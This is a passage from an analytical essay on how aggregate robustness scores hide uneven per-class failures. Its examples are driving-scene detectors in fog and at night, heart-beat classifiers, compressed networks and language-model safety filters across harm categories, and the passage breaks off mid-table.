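The published per-class drops count any gain as zero. For YOLO11m in fog, they are 0.64% for cars, 0% for buses, 0% for trucks and 10.22% for persons. These average 2.7%, but the published overall drop is 0% because the raw scores for buses and trucks rose, offsetting the losses. A signed per-class delta would have shown those gains directly.

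### "Moderately robust" at night

At night, the macro score of every detector fell by at least half, which is a clear warning. Much of that warning is lost in the study's final summary, the Weather Robustness Index (WRI):

WRI = mean of the macro scores in fog, rain, snow and at night / macro score in clear weather

For Faster R-CNN this gives

WRI = [(0.5998 + 0.4523 + 0.4696 + 0.2775) / 4] / 0.5594 = 0.804

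This is the highest value of the five detectors, and values from 0.80 to 0.89 count as "moderately robust" on the study's scale. Yet at night, Faster R-CNN's average precision fell by 80% for buses, from 0.508 to 0.102, and by 73% for trucks, from 0.479 to 0.131. It fell by 37% for persons.

The index averages over four classes and then over four conditions, so each combination of class and condition has a weight of one sixteenth. The loss of 80% for buses at night therefore lowers the index by less than 0.05. The index also includes gains, which the drop formula ignores. Faster R-CNN's macro score was 7% higher in fog than in clear weather, mostly because of trucks and buses, and this gain offsets part of the loss at night. If the index ignored the gain, it would be 0.786 and the label would change to "moderately weak".

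Such a ratio also favours detectors that start from a low score. YOLO11m's index, 0.747, was lower than Faster R-CNN's, but its average precision for persons was higher in all four conditions. At night it was 0.418, against 0.312 for Faster R-CNN. Someone choosing a pedestrian detector by the index could easily pick the worse one.

The two large losses at night are of different kinds. For buses, Faster R-CNN's recall fell from 0.585 to 0.246 (14 of 57 buses found), so this class did collapse. For trucks, recall fell only from 0.562 to 0.409 (9 of 22 trucks found), while precision fell from 0.433 to 0.071.

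Precision fell partly because trucks were far rarer at night. The clear test set had about 62 trucks per 100 images, and the night set had fewer than five. The published figures imply that Faster R-CNN made fewer false truck alarms at night, about 24 per 100 images compared with about 46 per 100 clear images. Much of the 73% fall in average precision therefore reflects how rare trucks were at night, and the fall in recall better shows how darkness affected truck detection.

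### Weather or place?

Mahin and colleagues' study can't separate the effect of fog or darkness from other differences between the clear and bad-weather images, because the two sets show different scenes. The clear scenes come from New York, San Francisco and other parts of the US, according to *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), and the bad-weather scenes come from Switzerland. Swiss buses may look unfamiliar to a detector that has only seen American ones, and people may stand farther from the camera in the Swiss scenes. The paper's statement that its design isolates the degradation "caused solely by environmental domain shift" is therefore too strong.

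ACDC allows a closer comparison, because Sakaridis and colleagues drove the route of every bad-weather recording again in clear daytime weather and matched the images by location. Testing the detectors on labelled versions of those clear images would remove most of the difference in location. BDD100K also contains many night scenes, so a tester could compare day and night using only US images.

The class scores may also partly reflect chance. Each detector was trained only once, so the study doesn't show how much the scores vary between runs. Some classes also have so few objects that detecting or missing one truck at night changes recall by 4.5 points, and one bus in fog by 4.3 points. All three YOLO detectors found 5 of the 22 trucks at night, but with so few trucks, the plausible range for their true recall is wide. The study also lists 1,661 rain images, whereas Sakaridis and colleagues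 list 1,000 in the whole of ACDC, a discrepancy that remains unexplained.

The loss for persons in fog is better supported than the gain for buses, because it is based on 238 people and appears in all five detectors. The share of that loss caused by fog is less certain.

This reading is possible because Mahin and colleagues reported precision, recall and average precision for each class, detector and condition, along with the number of objects in each test set. They also discuss the differences between classes at length and name buses as the most sensitive class in their abstract.

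### Pedestrians and cyclists in other driving tests

The study has no class for cyclists, although both image collections label riders. Other driving tests differ widely in which road users they report.

In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues published a table of scores for 19 classes in four conditions. They scored each class by the overlap between its predicted and true pixels, as a percentage of the total area the two cover. Trucks scored 8.3 at night and at least 61.7 in the other conditions. The mean over all classes at night was 59.2, and it would have been only 2.8 points higher if trucks had scored 61.7.

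Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026), in *DinoRADE*, report five types of road user in seven kinds of weather for a detector that combines radar and camera. They note that earlier work on the same dataset, K-Radar, mostly reported only sedans and "bus or truck". Their own table is a big improvement for pedestrians and cyclists, but its averages need care:

| Average precision (%) | Normal weather | Fog | Heavy snow |
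|---|---|---|---|
| Sedan | 71.52 | 83.84 | 66.43 |
| Bus or truck | 46.61 | not in test | 77.42 |
| Pedestrian | 0.99 | 50.98 | not in test |
| Motorcycle | 3.77 | not in test | not in test |
| Bicycle | 22.32 | not in test | not in test |
| Mean of the classes present | 29.04 | 67.41 | 71.93 |

The mean is more than twice as high in heavy snow as in normal weather, even though the detector did worse on sedans there. The heavy-snow test contains no pedestrians or cyclists, so its mean leaves out the classes with the lowest scores. The normal-weather mean would be 59.07 if it covered only sedans and buses or trucks. Differences in the pedestrian scores are also hard to attribute to weather. Leitgeb and colleagues explain that pedestrians made up 24% of the training objects in fog but only 1.6% in normal weather, and that the foggy scenes were simpler.

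Some tests include no results for people. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined how fog, low sun and partial obstruction affect perception of a single class, the stop sign. This suits their question of whether a car can stop in time at a sign, but the results can't be applied to pedestrians.

Taylor and colleagues include people and two-wheelers but pool them with vehicles when they report misses. They aim to keep the average share of missed objects per image below 20%. A YOLO detector with a confidence threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night on BDD100K. Lower thresholds for night brought the share back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. For someone running a detector, these figures are more useful than average precision because they give both kinds of error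 at the threshold in use, but they don't show which classes were missed. People make up 8.5% of the objects in Mahin and colleagues' fog set, so a detector that found every vehicle there and not one person would miss only 8.5% of all objects. Averaging over images, as Taylor and colleagues do, would change the exact figure, but a detector could still meet a limit on pooled misses when most of its misses were from one group of road users.

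## Can the classes that will suffer be known before the test?

A tester who knew in advance which classes a shift would damage could collect extra items for those classes and leave out the rest. The driving results cast some doubt on whether a tester can know this. In Mahin and colleagues' test, Faster R-CNN did worse on people and better on buses in fog, but at night its largest loss was on buses.

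### The weakest class depends on the damage

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with equal numbers of training images. For each network, they measured how far each class's accuracy was above or below the average. The patterns were nearly the same for every design, with a similarity above 0.93 on a scale where 1 means identical, and changing the training settings made little difference. Cats and dogs had the lowest accuracy. These results suggest that if one network has low accuracy on a class of clean images, other networks probably will too.

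Benz and colleagues then tested one network on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. Cats were the weakest class under adversarial attack, which makes tiny changes to an image to mislead the network, but dogs were the weakest under most corruptions, by a wide margin for frost and pixelation. A tester who checked only cats would therefore have missed the worst losses under most corruptions. Gaussian noise lowered average accuracy from 93.7% to 41.6%, but one class ("frog", if the classes are in the dataset's usual order) did much better than the others because the network assigned many images from other classes to it. Since the test covered a single network, small differences between classes may not recur in another.

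*DeepArrhythmia* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for a similar change. Its system sorts the beats in a heart recording into four classes: normal beats; supraventricular beats, which start too early in the upper part of the heart; ventricular beats, which start in the lower chambers; and fusion beats, in which a normal and a ventricular beat merge. A separate program first marks the position of each beat. The researchers damaged these markers in three ways in 400 ten-second segments. The table gives the fall in F1, in points, for the beats whose own markers they left unchanged.

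| Damage | Normal | Supraventricular | Ventricular | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A marker removed | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| A marker shifted | 1.4 | 13.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| A false marker added | 2.8 | 30.2 | 7.2 | 5.0 |

Supraventricular beats lost little when a marker was missing but 30 points when an extra one was added. The system recognises them mainly by their timing, and a false marker distorts the intervals between beats. An engineer who knew this might have predicted the loss, whereas one who went by rarity would have expected it in fusion beats, which make up less than 1% of the recordings.

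### Why some classes are more vulnerable

The most familiar explanation is a lack of training examples. Cygert and Czyżewski (2021) tested it in *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection* by pruning a detector of road users, which means setting some of its weights to zero so that it needs less computing power. They removed 70% of the network's filters, the groups of weights that respond to particular visual patterns. Mean average precision on Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German street scenes, fell from 0.367 to 0.324. Precision for cars, by far the most common class, fell only from 0.577 to 0.559, but for trains it fell from 0.222 to 0.100.

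Cygert and Czyżewski then repeated the training with a heavier penalty for errors on rare classes. Pruning now lowered the score for trains by 4.5 points instead of 12.2. This is better evidence than a correlation between rarity and loss, because only the class weighting had changed. They also name other causes, such as similar classes and partly hidden objects. On BDD100K, the detector's average precision for trains was zero both before and after pruning, so the rare class with the worst result showed no loss.

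Lack of examples can't explain the differences on CIFAR-10, because every class has the same number. Another cause is dependence on fine detail, which Li and colleagues examined by adding four levels of Gaussian noise to the same 400 segments of heart recordings, containing 5,374 beats. At the worst level, the signal had about four times the power of the noise, and the noise hid the small waves before and after each main spike but not the spike itself.

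| | Clean | Worst noise | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-F1 | 0.848 | 0.820 | −2.8 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.561 | 0.487 | −7.4 |
| F1, normal | 0.916 | 0.899 | −1.7 |
| F1, ventricular | 0.848 | 0.755 | −9.3 |
| Mean F1, supraventricular and fusion | 0.240 | 0.147 | −9.2 |

The last row follows from the published macro-F1 and the two rows above it. The system recognises ventricular beats largely by their shape, which the noise obscured. It relies more on rhythm to recognise normal beats, and Li and colleagues had kept the beat markers correct to study signal quality on its own. In a real recording, noise would probably also cause errors in the markers, so supraventricular beats could lose considerably more.

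Macro-F1 showed the damage here more clearly than micro-F1 did. Averaging over only four classes diluted the losses little, and no class gained to offset them. As in the ten-class example, though, the fall in macro-F1 alone doesn't identify the classes that suffered. The type of signal corruption mattered here too. A slow drift in the signal, at the same strength as the worst noise, lowered macro-F1 by only 2.0 points, because the system filters out such drift before it classifies the beats.

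A class is also at risk if another class closely resembles it. Benz and colleagues found that their network mistook cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups, the network often confused classes within the group "people" but almost never confused people with reptiles. Damage that removes the few features separating two similar classes can therefore be serious for one or both of them. Benz and colleagues inferred from the pattern of errors that similarity was the cause, but they did not test this by making classes more or less alike. Similarity also doesn't show which of the two classes will lose more, since cats did worse under attack and dogs did worse under most corruptions.

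Finally, a system may assign doubtful cases from other classes to a single class, as happened with "frog" under Gaussian noise. In the heart recordings, that class is "normal". Even without added noise, the system labelled 354 of 388 fusion beats as normal. Li and colleagues also tested a version that received no picture of the waveform. That version misclassified 143 supraventricular beats that the full system identified correctly, and it labelled 138 of them as normal. When detail is missing, the system tends to label doubtful beats as the most common class. But all classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common, so a tester can't always identify the class that receives the doubtful cases by its size. Benz and colleagues also report this effect only for Gaussian noise.

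### Wrong labels in the training data

*Beyond Small-Loss* (Li and Wang, 2026), a study of skin-lesion images, uses "noise" to mean wrong labels rather than damaged images. Li and Wang took 25,331 images in eight classes and changed 40% of the training labels to a similar diagnosis, for instance from melanoma to ordinary mole. They then compared several training methods, including Co-Teaching. In Co-Teaching, two networks learn side by side, and each selects the training images with the smallest errors for the other to learn from, on the assumption that large errors indicate wrong labels.

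| Recall (%) | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 67.4 | 82.5 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 48.6 | 83.9 |
| Melanoma | 44.2 | 56.6 |
| Benign keratosis | 39.4 | 44.7 |
| Actinic keratosis | 54.9 | 13.2 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 52.6 | 0.0 |
| Dermatofibroma | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Vascular lesion | 71.6 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 53.6 | 35.1 |

With Co-Teaching, the classifier labelled 68% of all images correctly but recognised none from three classes. One of these, squamous cell carcinoma, is malignant. The mean recall of only 35.1% does indicate a serious failure.

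This result only partly supports using rarity to predict which classes will suffer. The four rarest classes all lost recall, and the four most common all gained. But with ordinary training on the same wrong labels, vascular lesions had the highest recall of any class, despite being one of the two rarest. Two other methods designed for wrong labels also did best on vascular lesions, with recalls of about 85%.

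The collapse needed a combination of conditions. When Li and Wang changed the same share of labels at random, Co-Teaching had a mean recall of 50.5%, compared with 45.4% for ordinary training. It also did well on blood-cell images with labels changed to similar classes, reaching 94.1%, but the largest class there was only about five times the size of the smallest. In the skin data the ratio was 54 according to the paper's text, although the class sizes listed with the recalls give about 27. According to Li and Wang, rare classes with many wrong labels produce large errors, so Co-Teaching stops selecting their images. Rarity therefore harmed these classes mainly because of how Co-Teaching chose its training data.

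### Compressing the model

Changes to the model can also harm some classes much more than others. Hooker, Courville and colleagues examined pruning and quantisation, which stores a network's weights with fewer digits, in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). They trained 30 networks for each level of pruning to separate the effect of compression from the usual variation between training runs. They then tested whether accuracy on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy.

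| Compression | Overall accuracy (%) | Classes significantly affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46 | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.87 | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.02 | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.60 | 637 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65 | 58 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10 | 144 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed point | 76.46 | 119 |

Removing half of the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than one point but affected 170 classes. Some of these classes did better than the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains. The smallest counts of affected classes mean little, because a test with a 5% threshold would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance. Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation harms individual classes less than pruning does. This is true in comparison with heavy pruning, but fixed-point 8-bit quantisation affected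 more classes than removing 30% of the weights, even though the two networks had the same overall accuracy.

To find out which kinds of images pruning affected, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images. A fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, was required for 43.6% of the images that pruned and unpruned networks typically classified differently, compared with 8.9% of the others. Wrong or inadequate labels and images with several objects were also more common in the first group. Similarity between classes therefore seems to matter under compression as well.

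Pruning also makes networks more sensitive to corruption, and to some types more than others. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy was 40% lower than the unpruned network's under one type of noise and 8% lower under a change in brightness. These figures are averages over all classes, but they suggest that a developer should repeat the corruption test after compressing a model.

### A removable cause

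*Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, September 2026), a study of software that detects attacks on internet-connected devices, found that most of the damage from shrinking the model was avoidable. Uneven losses like those Hooker and colleagues found may therefore not be an inevitable result of making a model smaller. The detector sorts network traffic into 34 classes, one harmless and 33 for types of attack. Biswas trained it five times and pruned each version by removing 80% of the weights in every layer. Average accuracy fell from 0.708 to 0.552 and macro-F1 from 0.542 to 0.271. Pruning damaged 17 classes, where a class counted as damaged if its recall fell by at least 10 points and by more than twice its usual variation in at least three of the five versions.

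The main cause was the first layer, which has only 192 weights. Pruning left 38 of them and cut off nearly half of the layer's 64 filters from the input. The network also stores an average output for each filter and uses it to rescale the signal. After pruning and retraining, some of these averages were wrong. Biswas tested two ways to prevent the damage and one way to repair it.

| Version | Macro-F1 | Damaged classes |
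|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.542 | – |
| 80% removed from every layer | 0.271 | 17 |
| Same, but first layer left intact | 0.529 | 2 |
| Smallest 80% removed across the whole network | 0.527 | 0 |
| 80% removed from every layer, stored averages recomputed | 0.502 | 1 |

Leaving the first layer intact prevented about 95% of the loss in macro-F1 while keeping only 154 more weights. Recomputing the averages recovered 85% without changing any weight. Two networks of other designs, with a similar number of weights or fewer, lost at most 0.096, so the number of weights alone can't explain the collapse. Both fixes helped less on a second dataset, where leaving the first layer intact prevented about 75% of the loss and recomputing the averages recovered only 38%. Biswas also tried 8-bit weights in the final layer and 16-bit storage for the model, and neither changed the scores noticeably.

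Rarity was a poor guide to the size of these losses. Recall fell by 81.5 points for one type of flood attack, which overwhelms a device with traffic, but by only 5.3 points for SQL injection, a rare attack on websites. Recall for SQL injection fell by the same 5.3 points when Biswas pruned the first layer so heavily that the detector hardly worked at all. The unpruned detector had evidently recognised only about 5% of these attacks, so the small loss doesn't show that it was robust to them.

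The class that lost the most also changed with the severity of the pruning. With 38 weights left in the first layer, it was the attack "Mirai-greip_flood", while "Mirai-udpplain" lost 28.3 points. With 19 weights left, "Mirai-udpplain" lost 98.8 points, more than any other class. The milder test alone would not have identified "Mirai-udpplain" as the most vulnerable class.

Biswas attributes the damage that remained after protecting the first layer to the similarity between classes. The detector has to distinguish between floods from one source (DoS) and floods from many sources at once (DDoS), which look much alike.

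| Change in recall (points) | First layer intact | Pruned across the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| DoS, TCP flood | −20.5 | −30.4 |
| DDoS, TCP flood | +18.0 | +24.6 |
| DoS, UDP flood | +9.9 | +1.9 |
| DDoS, UDP flood | −16.5 | −2.4 |

Macro-F1 fell by less than 1.5 points in both versions, partly because gains in some classes offset losses in others. A tester could have used similarity to find the right pairs of classes, but not to predict which class in each pair would suffer. With the first layer intact, the single-source attack suffered for TCP and the many-source attack for UDP. The count of damaged classes also understates the damage. Pruning across the whole network lowered recall for the single-source TCP flood by 30 points on average, but the count was zero because only two of the five versions met the criterion.

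### How far suspicion can guide a test

It is reasonable to suspect that rare classes will suffer, especially if a model has little capacity or a training method discards difficult examples. But rarity does not reliably predict the size of a loss. Common classes can collapse, and a rare class that the system barely recognises can lose only a few points. Clean recall and the clean confusion matrix also help, because they show which classes are already failing and which ones the system confuses. Knowing which features a system relies on can help even more, as the supraventricular beats show.

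Even so, these clues are better at explaining losses after a test than at predicting them beforehand. A shortlist of vulnerable classes based on one type of damage, or one change to the model, may be wrong for another. For example, Song and colleagues found that different methods of repairing a tampered model harmed mostly different classes.

Checking only the suspected classes also saves little work, because once a tester has run the system on labelled items, calculating recall for every class takes almost no extra effort. Suspicions are useful for deciding which items to collect and label, which is the expensive part. A tester with a limited budget can collect more examples of rare or easily confused classes, but should still report recall for every class. A safety-critical class needs enough examples even if nothing suggests that it is vulnerable.

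## Do safety filters for language models fail unevenly across kinds of harm?

A safety filter, also called a guardrail model, is a classifier that checks requests to a language model, or the model's answers, and labels each one safe or unsafe. The application then blocks whatever the filter labels unsafe. A written policy defines what counts as unsafe, usually by listing harm categories such as hate speech, self-harm and fraud. These categories, along with "safe", are the classes. Filters recognise some kinds of harm far better than others, but developers mostly compare filters by a single score that doesn't separate the categories.

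### One F1 for everything unsafe

The usual score is the F1 of a single class, "unsafe", which covers all kinds of harm. As *RePolicy* (2026) notes, this score excludes the items that a filter correctly lets through. *TRACE* (2026) gives the typical justification that a high F1 means the filter blocks unsafe content and lets safe content pass. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) compares more than 30 filters using one such F1 per dataset.

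Pooling all harms under one "unsafe" label is practical because an application needs only one decision, to block or to pass. Filters also use different lists of categories, so "unsafe" is often the only label they share. Because of these differences, *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) leaves several well-known filters out of its comparison.

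A pooled F1 can hide the loss of a whole category. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful requests, 30 of which concern self-harm.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm requests blocked (of 30) | 28 | 2 |
| Other harmful requests blocked (of 970) | 922 | 922 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 50 | 50 |
| F1 for "unsafe" | 0.950 | 0.936 |

The filter now lets through 28 of the 30 self-harm requests, but its overall F1 has fallen by only 1.4 points because self-harm makes up 3% of the harmful items. If self-harm had started at an F1 of 0.90, macro-F1 over seven categories would have fallen by about 11 points.

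Averaging F1 over datasets or tasks can still hide uneven failure across kinds of harm. *RePolicy* gives each of its six datasets the same weight, and *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) weights each task by its number of test items, so the largest tasks count most. In both papers, each F1 score already combines different kinds of harm before it is averaged.

### What the pooled score leaves out

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues report both overall and per-category results for Llama Guard 3, an open filter from Meta. The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, blocked 4,241 of 5,761 harmful prompts and 29 of 600 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.846 on "unsafe". They calculated F1 for each of seven categories on a part of the test with 1,176 harmful prompts.

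| Category | Prompts | F1, 8 billion parameters | F1, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 0.610 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 0.762 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.616 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.634 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.407 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 0.417 |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.384 | 0.366 |
| Macro-F1 | 1,176 | 0.556 | 0.545 |

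Replacing the larger version with the smaller one would lower macro-F1 by 1.1 points. F1 for physical harm would fall by 16.5 points, but a 12.1-point gain for hate and defamation would offset most of that loss in the average.

The gap between 0.846 and 0.556 overstates how much harm gets through in the weak categories. If the filter blocks a fraud request but labels it "harmful advice", the category score falls even though the user gets no answer. For a filter that only has to block, the most useful figure is the share of requests in each category that it blocks under any label.

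Like any F1, the pooled score also depends on how common the positive class is, which here is harmful prompts. More than 90% of the prompts in this test are harmful, whereas most real requests are harmless. If 1% were harmful and the filter kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, its F1 would be 0.23 instead of 0.846.

### Poly-Guard's results by category

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison by category. It extracts over 400 risk categories from more than 150 policies issued by companies, regulators and professional bodies. For each rule, language models wrote examples that break it and harmless examples on the same topic. The paper tests 19 filters on these examples.

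On Instagram's policies, the filters' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Harmful and harmless items are about equally common in this test, so a filter that blocked everything would have an F1 of about 0.667. On average, the filters did only slightly better than that on hate speech and far worse on identity misrepresentation. These averages include several filters that flagged almost nothing in any area, so they are a better summary of the field than of any one product.

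Kang and colleagues also compared four versions of Llama Guard on 23 Instagram categories. Average F1 rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, and F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. F1 for hate speech reached 0.777 in the third version but fell to 0.734 in the fourth.

The published scores include a much larger loss between the last two versions. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter third version with the fourth on some of the 12 groups of rules.

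| Rules | F1, version 3 | F1, version 4 | Recall, version 3 | Recall, version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 0.370 | 0.053 | 0.387 | 0.038 |
| GDPR (EU data protection law) | 0.327 | 0.060 | 0.245 | 0.034 |
| Code generation | 0.138 | 0.390 | 0.075 | 0.290 |
| Law | 0.442 | 0.566 | 0.492 | 0.658 |
| Mean of all 12 groups | 0.441 | 0.459 | 0.371 | 0.405 |

Mean F1 and mean recall both rose, while recall for two groups of rules fell to less than a sixth of its earlier value. Each group contains many harm categories, so the means hid losses in whole groups of classes rather than in single classes. Meta did not build Llama Guard to enforce these two EU laws, so a customer could hardly blame it for the low scores. But a customer who relied on version 3 for this purpose would have lost most of its protection by upgrading to a version with higher mean scores.

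In one test, severe harms were harder to disguise from filters than milder ones. Kang and colleagues took harmful items that five leading filters had all caught and altered them to evade detection. In the part of the test based on the EU AI Act, the altered items got past the filters less often in the eight categories of practices that the Act prohibits, such as subliminal manipulation, than in less strictly regulated categories, such as insurance bias. WildGuard, a filter from the research institute AllenAI, missed almost none of the altered items in the prohibited categories. Kang and colleagues suggest that severe harms are easier to recognise and better covered in training, but they tested neither explanation. Because the test left out every item that any of the five filters had missed in its original form, it doesn't show that filters catch a larger share of severe harms in ordinary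 use.

### Harms that are rare in training

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) give some evidence in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* that coverage in training matters, though they measured how often language models give harmful answers, not how well a filter detects harm. They took three models from which others had removed the built-in safety behaviour and retrained them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of safe and unsafe answers to make a model favour the safe one. Their own method adds the pairs in order of difficulty and trains in stages.

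Harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 14% of training but 39% of the test.

| Harmful answers (%) | Rare categories | Common categories |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 29.7 | 16.5 |
| Staged method | 7.5 | 4.4 |

The staged method reduced the gap from 13.2 points to 3.1, but the relative gap hardly changed. The models still gave harmful answers about 1.7 times as often in the rare categories, compared with 1.8 times under standard DPO.

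The overall result also depends on the test's mix of categories. The standard method's rates give an overall rate of 21.7% with the test's mix but would give 18.3% with the training mix, so a developer who tested on the training mix would underestimate the problem. The comparison doesn't prove that rarity caused the difference, since Kumar and colleagues did not vary the amount of training data for each category separately. The rare categories may also contain harder requests.

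### A new domain, a new rule, a new model

Harmful and legitimate medical requests can look alike. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested filters on 1,100 harmful medical queries, 110 in each of ten categories, and on 1,000 harmless clinical questions. OpenAI's moderation filter blocked 46.0% of the harmful queries and 0.2% of the harmless questions. The small version of Llama Guard 3 blocked 98.6% of the harmful queries but also 7.4% of the harmless questions. A filter can therefore have high recall in a specialised domain such as medicine, though in this test high recall came with many more false alarms.

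In the same study, Grok-4.3 gave unsafe answers to 8.7% of all queries but to 75.5% of those about chemical and biological weapons. This category accounts for about 83 of its 96 unsafe answers. In the other nine categories combined, the rate was about 1.3%.

A filter can also miss more violations after the policy changes. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) added a clause under which an assistant breaks the policy by merely agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver, which had been trained only on harmful content, had about 12 points lower recall for this clause than for the clauses covered in their training. WildGuard, whose training included such cases, caught 91% of the violations, which suggests that the gap came from missing training rather than the difficulty of the clause. Sandoval and Topcu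 then added a small correction layer, trained on examples labelled under the new policy, that reverses decisions that are probably wrong. It brought recall for the new clause to within 1.8 points of recall for the other clauses.

Some filters classify embeddings, the lists of numbers with which another model represents text. Updating that model may change the numbers. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such a change for a detector of toxic comments. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that it rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one, fell from 85–90% to about 50%, no better than guessing. The detector was highly confident in 72% of its errors, so its confidence was little help in spotting them.

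This is weaker evidence about real updates than it first appears. Random noise of the stated size in each of 896 dimensions adds up to a rotation of about 30 degrees, not the roughly one degree that Sahoo and colleagues describe. They also caution that real updates may change embeddings in other ways. Because the test has only one harmful class, it can't show whether detection would get worse for some kinds of harm than for others.

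### When the categories come out even

The small Llama Guard's recall on medical harm must be fairly even across categories, because it missed 15 queries in total. Even if all 15 were in the same category, it would still have blocked 95 of that category's 110 queries, or 86%. A high pooled recall therefore guarantees a minimum recall for every category that is large enough. The 46.0% for OpenAI's filter is too low to rule out complete failure in some categories. Its 506 blocked queries could include all of four categories, part of a fifth and none of the other five.

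A filter can perform evenly across kinds of harm and still perform poorly. In Poly-Guard, the same small version of Llama Guard was one of the most consistent filters, with an F1 between 0.460 and 0.518 on all 12 groups of rules. Its precision was close to 0.5 throughout, as a coin toss's would be when half of the items are harmful.

*Yuvion LLM* (Yuvion Team at Alibaba, 2026) reports that its larger model scored between 92.3 and 95.7 for advertising, gambling and fraud, abuse, and pornography, but only 57.2 for spam. The paper's headline average of 94.2 excludes spam; including it lowers the average to 86.8. Safety training raised the smaller model's average from its base model's 77.0 to 82.8, but its spam score fell from 60.9 to 41.9.

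### Categories without fixed borders

The Yuvion Team attributes the low spam scores to unclear boundaries between categories, because ordinary messages on shopping platforms can look much like spam. Unclear boundaries are more common with harm categories than with buses or heartbeats. A request can involve both fraud and the disclosure of private data, yet most tests give it a single label. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues separate harmful advice from illicit acts partly by whether the text gives advice or instructions for a crime, and people may well disagree about which it gives.

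They conclude that unclear definitions, rather than a lack of capacity, explain the weak categories, since large and small filters struggled with the same ones. This is plausible but not certain, because most of the small filters were trained on labels produced by the larger Llama Guard and may have inherited its weaknesses. No one checked how well the test's category labels agree with human judgement, either.

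Policies also differ between providers, which makes it hard to tell whether a filter has failed or is following a different policy. Islam and colleagues trained the same type of filter on different datasets. The version trained on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot requests, had an F1 of 83.7 on the ToxicChat test set but 73.8 on the WildGuardMix test set, where a version trained on matching data reached 88.9. The two datasets differ both in their requests and in the rules people used to label them, and it's impossible to tell from the scores alone how much each difference matters. A tester therefore has to choose one policy and relabel the test items under it before comparing recall for each category.

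A filter assigns the class "safe" when no harm category seems to fit. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues found that most missed harmful prompts were labelled safe rather than placed in a neighbouring harm category, with hate and defamation affected most. When they trained a small filter without extra weight for rare categories, its F1 for self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196, and the share of all harmful prompts it blocked fell from 49% to 26%. False alarms also fell, from 16.7% to 9.0%, because the filter labelled more of everything as safe. Sandoval and Topcu point out that harmful items a filter misses look like ordinary traffic and leave the count of blocked items unchanged. An operator who watches only that count may not notice them.

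## Where do the missed cases go, and what lies hidden inside a class?

Recall shows how many items of a class a system missed, but not which labels they received instead or whether they have something in common. In a safety filter, the label a missed item receives determines whether a harmful request is still blocked.

### Two systems with the same recall

Suppose two systems sort image regions from a car's camera into pedestrians, cyclists and background. The test has 100 pedestrians, 100 cyclists and 1,000 background regions. In clear weather, both systems recognise 90 pedestrians and mislabel five as "cyclist" and five as "background". In fog, both recognise only 60. System A labels the other 40 "cyclist", and System B labels them "background". Fog doesn't change the results for the other two classes. Each system labels five cyclists "pedestrian" and five "background", and it labels ten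 background regions "pedestrian" and ten "cyclist".

| In fog | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians labelled "cyclist" | 40 | 0 |
| Pedestrians labelled "background" | 0 | 40 |
| Recall, pedestrian | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| F1, pedestrian | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| F1, cyclist | 0.750 | 0.900 |
| F1, background | 0.987 | 0.968 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.808 | 0.851 |

A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist will usually still brake, though it may misjudge how fast the person is moving. System B labels the missed pedestrians as background, so the car has no reason to brake. Both systems have the same F1 for pedestrians because the formula counts misses the same way whichever class they are assigned to. Macro-F1 is four points higher for System B, the more dangerous system, because 40 misclassified pedestrians lower the F1 of the small cyclist class much more than that of a background class of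 1,000.

### Comparing confusion matrices

To see where the missed items went, a tester divides each row of both confusion matrices by its total, so that every cell becomes a share of the true class. Subtracting the clean matrix from the shifted one then gives the change in each cell. For the pedestrian row, in percentage points:

| Change from clear weather to fog | "Pedestrian" | "Cyclist" | "Background" |
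|---|---|---|---|
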